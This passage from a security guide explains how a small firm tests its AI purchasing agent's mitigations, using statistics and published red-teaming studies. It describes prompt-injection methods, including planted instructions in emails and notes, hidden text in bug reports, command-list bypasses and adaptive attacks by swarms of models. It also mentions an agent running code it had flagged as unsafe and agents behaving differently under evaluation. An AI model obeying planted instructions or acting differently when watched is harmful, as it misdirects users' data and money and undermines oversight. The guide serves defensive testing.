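| R5 | A signed order, replayed after 2 minutes and after 30 | The supplier rejects both copies |
| R6 | A mailbox that answers everything | The agent stops after eight replies |
| R7 | Five orders reconstructed from the log, and an attempt to edit it | The log accounts for all five, and the edit fails |

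The limit of 20 in R1 is based on the estimate in that row. The firm expects its checks to cut errors from five a year to one, so it expects them to miss 20% of errors.

A gateway that blocked every message would pass most of these trials, so the firm mixes in correct messages and counts how many arrive. In *AgentRedBench*, a test of agents connected to business software, Dingeto and Leeney (2026) similarly propose a joint score that requires the attack to fail and the user's task to succeed.

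The firm should also run each trial on a test copy with the mitigation switched off. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, the rule-checking system Progent cut successful attacks from 25.8% to 4.2% on average across three simulated workplaces. But in one of the three, no attack succeeded even without Progent, because the agent read the planted instructions and ignored them, so the trials there couldn't show whether Progent stops attacks. *AutoDojo* (2026) found the same problem with a newer model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Only 0.3% of a standard set of attacks succeeded against it with no defence.

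The trial should look like ordinary work to the agent. ASD's ACSC warns that agents may behave differently during an evaluation, so the dummy mailbox needs a plausible supplier's name and some old correspondence. The R4a trial also has to run over several sessions, because a planted note, like those in Trojan Hippo Bench, may do nothing until a later session.

### Mitigations that existed and failed

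In a penetration test, people try to break into a system with its owner's permission. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) report two such tests that their IBM Research team ran in 2025 on proprietary agent products. One product was an assistant that reads a software project's bug reports and proposes fixes. Afterwards, the testers asked the developers what protection they had relied on.

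| Mitigation | What the developers expected | What the testers found |
|---|---|---|
| Human approval | A developer who tags a report for the assistant consents to whatever it does | A report could contain text that the assistant read but the web page did not display |
| A list of permitted commands | The assistant can run only harmless commands | Some permitted commands could start other programs, and a match with the list skipped the check for forbidden ones |
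| Existing monitoring | Logs and alarms reveal unusual activity | The activity came from a trusted internal service, so it raised no alarm |

The testers ran their own commands on the assistant's host and could reach copies of other projects' code. In the second product, a platform for building agents, the model identified a piece of code as potentially unsafe but still ran it.

All three mitigations in the table existed and would have passed a check that they were switched on. The study shows how such mitigations fail but not how often, because it covers only two products and gives no failure rates. The testers also had the assistant's source code, although they believe a determined attacker could have worked out much the same without it.

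The furniture maker needs two kinds of test for each row. The first checks that the mitigation is in place. For R1, a script can do this every morning by sending a message to an unlisted address and checking that the gateway holds it. In the second, a person tries to get around the mitigation. For R1, the tester looks for any way to reach an unlisted address, such as a copied recipient, a forwarding rule, a web form or a calendar invitation.

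A rule in code normally gives the same answer to the same input, so a tester learns little more from sending one bad draft 100 times than from sending it once. Trying ten different routes could expose ten different gaps. The tester should also delete the policy file on a test copy and confirm that the gateway then sends nothing.

### What a clean result shows

A model can respond differently to the same message, so for anything that depends on its behaviour the number of trials matters. Suppose the agent fails with probability *p* each time and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

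(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

This is the **rule of three**, and it works well for more than about 30 trials. The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in 10,000 similar cases |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 1,400 |
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

If the firm watches 300 ordinary messages and none goes astray, up to about 100 of the year's 10,000 messages could still go astray. The firm already believes that only 5 would do so without any checks, so this result adds almost nothing to what it knows. If that estimate is right, the firm would see 300 clean messages 86% of the time with every check switched off. It would need about 6,000 clean messages in a row to show that the rate is below 5 in 10,000.

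Testing with planted errors is much more efficient. If the checks catch all of 300 planted errors, they probably miss at most 1% of such errors, which is an average of 0.05 a year if the firm expects five. But the planted errors have to resemble the real ones. If the tester plants only wrong addresses, the result doesn't show how well the checks catch wrong attachments.

The same arithmetic applies to false alarms. Dingeto and Leeney built a filter that flagged none of 110 harmless pieces of text, and report an upper bound of 2.7% on its false alarm rate. If the furniture maker's messages were similar, the filter could still block up to 270 harmless ones in 10,000.

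*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, applies the rule to drug trials that found no side effects. It advises asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, how many patients they studied and for how long. At the furniture maker, a tester who watches only the dummy mailbox would miss a message sent through a web form.

The firm can add up its quarterly results only if nothing relevant has changed between tests. Three clean tests of 100 then count as one clean test of 300. A new model or a rewritten policy check resets the count to zero.

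### Why an attacker breaks the rule

The rule of three assumes that future cases will resemble the trials. That is reasonable for mistakes but not for attacks, because an attacker learns from failures and reuses whatever works.

CAISI, the NIST centre that evaluates AI models, published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* in January 2025. It tested an agent running on an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using AgentDojo, a public set of simulated office tasks with planted instructions. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Testers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model on some of the tasks and tried them on the others. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in three other simulated settings, so an attacker may not need to know much about the agent's surroundings.

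CAISI also repeated five attacks 25 times each, which raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, the rate after 25 attempts would have been close to 100%. The lower figure suggests that some attacks nearly always work against a given task while others rarely do. CAISI therefore recommends reporting each harmful action separately, since sending a harmless email and stealing a customer file should not count equally.

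Those figures are nearly two years old, and models have become much harder to attack. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attackers could read the conversation before writing their text, which a stranger emailing the purchasing agent cannot do, but each attack had only one turn to work.

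CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, which analyses the same data, reports that attacks that beat the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the weaker ones too. An attacker can therefore develop an attack on one model and use it on another. Because a fixed set of attacks soon goes out of date, the organisers have repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026 according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

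The newest results show how much a test's outcome depends on the attacker. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) had 16 copies of a model work together on each attack, sharing notes and the best attempts so far. They tried this on 100 scenarios against Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

| Attacking model | Attempts allowed per scenario | Scenarios in which the target resisted |
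|---|---|---|
| Any of three weaker Gemini models | 150 | 100 of 100 |
| Gemini 4 Argon itself | 150 | 87 of 100 |
| Gemini 4 Argon itself | 320 | 66 of 100 |

Based on the first row alone, the rule of three would give a failure rate of 3% or less. Against the same target, a better attacker raised the rate to 13%, and more attempts raised it to 34%.

Kurakin and colleagues had switched off Google's defences outside the model, and the attacker's goals were harmless, such as recording a health reading during a tutoring task. A model might be more likely to resist a request to steal data. In a smaller test on an older model with those defences on, their method still succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 attempts per scenario, while a publicly available attack program succeeded in 2.

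Filters have the same weakness. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found that some defences that did well against fixed attacks let through up to 50% of adaptive ones, in a test on 40 cases selected because they were vulnerable. Progent's rules in code did better in a small test, where 2.6% of attacks succeeded after being redesigned to beat them. A failed search for attacks may only mean that the search was poor. *RAISED* (2026) tried an adaptive attack program that never received a useful signal to learn from, and does not present the result as evidence of robustness.

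### AgentRedBench

AgentRedBench is closer to the purchasing agent's work than most tests. It has 215 scenarios across 24 business services, including Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. A user makes an ordinary request that leaves a detail unspecified, such as asking the agent to send a summary to "the account owner". The attacker controls only some text that the agent will read, and uses it to fill in that detail, for example with a different address. An attacking model writes new text for each run and gets up to five attempts, with feedback after each.

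Without a filter, attacks succeeded in 32% of scenarios against Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most resistant of eight models, and in 81% against Gemini 3 Flash. Dingeto and Leeney kept only scenarios in which an attack had already worked at least partly on Claude Haiku 4.5, so the rates are higher than a random selection of scenarios would give. The comparison between models is more reliable than the rates.

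The filter cut the attack success rate from about 87% to about 11% on scenarios that had succeeded against three of the models. It detected 99.2% of attacks written by the models that had produced its training examples, but only 85.5% and 90.0% of those written by two other models. A firm that tests its filter with attacks from the filter's own developer would get the highest of these detection rates.

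Attacks that tried to widen a clearly limited request almost never worked. When the user wrote "update only the description", for example, at most 2% succeeded. The furniture maker can therefore name the order, the recipient and the permitted change in the standard tasks it gives its agent. The address lookup in R1 would also stop the attack in the example.

### Testing with a person who adapts

The furniture maker cannot run many attacking models every quarter, but it can hire a tester for two days a year. The tester should see the table, because a real attacker may learn how the defences work. The tester should also try to cause a specific harm, such as getting the budget sent to an outside address.

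The test record needs more than "passed" so that a reader can judge how hard the tester tried. A useful entry reads: "One tester, two days, 140 attempts, saw the agent's replies and the policy rules; no budget figure left the firm." It would be wrong to apply the rule of three to the 140 attempts and claim a failure rate of at most about 2%.

The firm can also make it harder for an attacker to learn from failed attempts. The assistant that Eykholt and colleagues tested gave detailed feedback even when an attack failed, so anyone could use their own project to refine an attack before trying it elsewhere. The purchasing agent's gateway should answer every blocked request from a stranger with the same short sentence.

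If the tester succeeds, the firm should look for a limit in code that would have stopped the harm, not just update a filter to catch the tester's email.

### A failed test and a revised row

The first quarterly test of R1 went badly. The firm kept the old entries and added new ones with dates.

| Date | Entry in R1 |
|---|---|
| 1 September 2026 | Residual risk: 1 a year, about $4,000. Evidence: an estimate. Accepted for 6 months. |
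| 1 December 2026 | **Test failed.** 32 of 100 planted errors got through: 20 replies that copied in an unlisted address, and 12 drafts with a wrong order number. Residual risk: 1.6 a year, about $4,000 each. Acceptance withdrawn. Until the repair, an employee approves every reply that copies anyone in. |
| 4 December 2026 | The gateway now checks every recipient. In a new set of 100 drafts, 12 errors got through, all with a wrong order number. Residual risk: 1 a year, about $4,000. Accepted by the managing director until 1 March 2027. |

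The table already required an employee to approve any new recipient on an existing thread. The contractor had applied this rule to the To line but forgotten the CC line, so a check that the rule existed would have passed.

The figure of 1.6 is 5 × 0.32. The second test suggests 5 × 0.12 = 0.6 errors a year, but with only 100 drafts the true miss rate could be as high as about 20%, so the firm keeps its September figure of 1, which is now based on a measurement. The second test used new drafts because the contractor had seen the first set and could have fixed the gateway only for those drafts.

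### Events that require a new review

In an example from ASD's ACSC, an organisation checked a procurement agent's permissions only when it first deployed the agent, although other agents later came to rely on the agent's output. A quarterly review would catch some changes like this late, so the furniture maker also reviews the table whenever one of these events occurs.

| Event | Example | What to check first |
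|---|---|---|
| New channel | Suppliers can send the agent text messages | How the channel identifies senders (R2), and whether the recipient check covers it (R1) |
| New tool | A freight calculator | What it can read and where it can send data (R3, R4b) |
| New model | The provider retires the old version | Every trial that depends on the model's behaviour (R1, R2, R4a) |
| New permission | The agent may book deliveries | What the permission allows in combination with the others |
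| New counterpart | A second supplier connects its own agent | Keys, message format and the cap on open orders (R4c, R5) |
| Incident | A supplier reports a stolen mailbox | The affected row, and every row that shares its mitigation |
| Expired acceptance | The three months for R3 run out | Whether the reason for accepting the risk still holds |

A new model is the easiest of these to overlook, because the provider may replace it without the firm changing anything. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of 205 test cases on six related agent products. On OpenClaw, attempts to steal data never succeeded with GPT-5.4-Mini but succeeded 20% of the time with Kimi K2.5. The software around the model mattered as much. Attempts to spread to other computers succeeded 8% of the time on OpenClaw and 67% on a variant called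 KimiClaw, both running Kimi K2.5. The cases cover 13 categories, so each percentage rests on few cases, but a gap that large is unlikely to be chance. The firm should keep the same model version where the provider allows it, and repeat its trials before switching.

A review after an incident should also cover the response. ASD's ACSC recommends testing incident procedures regularly, so once a year the furniture maker presses the agent's stop button during working hours and times how long the agent takes to stop.

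### Signs of a neglected table

A neglected table can look like a good one at first glance, but the managing director can find most signs of neglect without knowing anything about security.

- **Rows have no owner**, or the owner has left the firm. Nobody receives the reminder to run the test.
- **Every residual risk is low.** In a system that reads strangers' emails and spends money, this usually means that someone chose the ratings to end a meeting.
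- **Nobody has tested the mitigations.** The test column is empty, or it repeats the mitigation in other words, such as "confirm that access control is in place".
- **No test has ever failed.** Either the tests are too easy or people leave out the bad results.
- **The table describes an older agent.** The agent has five tools and the drawing shows three.

The last sign is the most urgent, because the two missing tools have no rows, and so no mitigations, owners or tests. The firm should switch off both tools until it has added rows for them.
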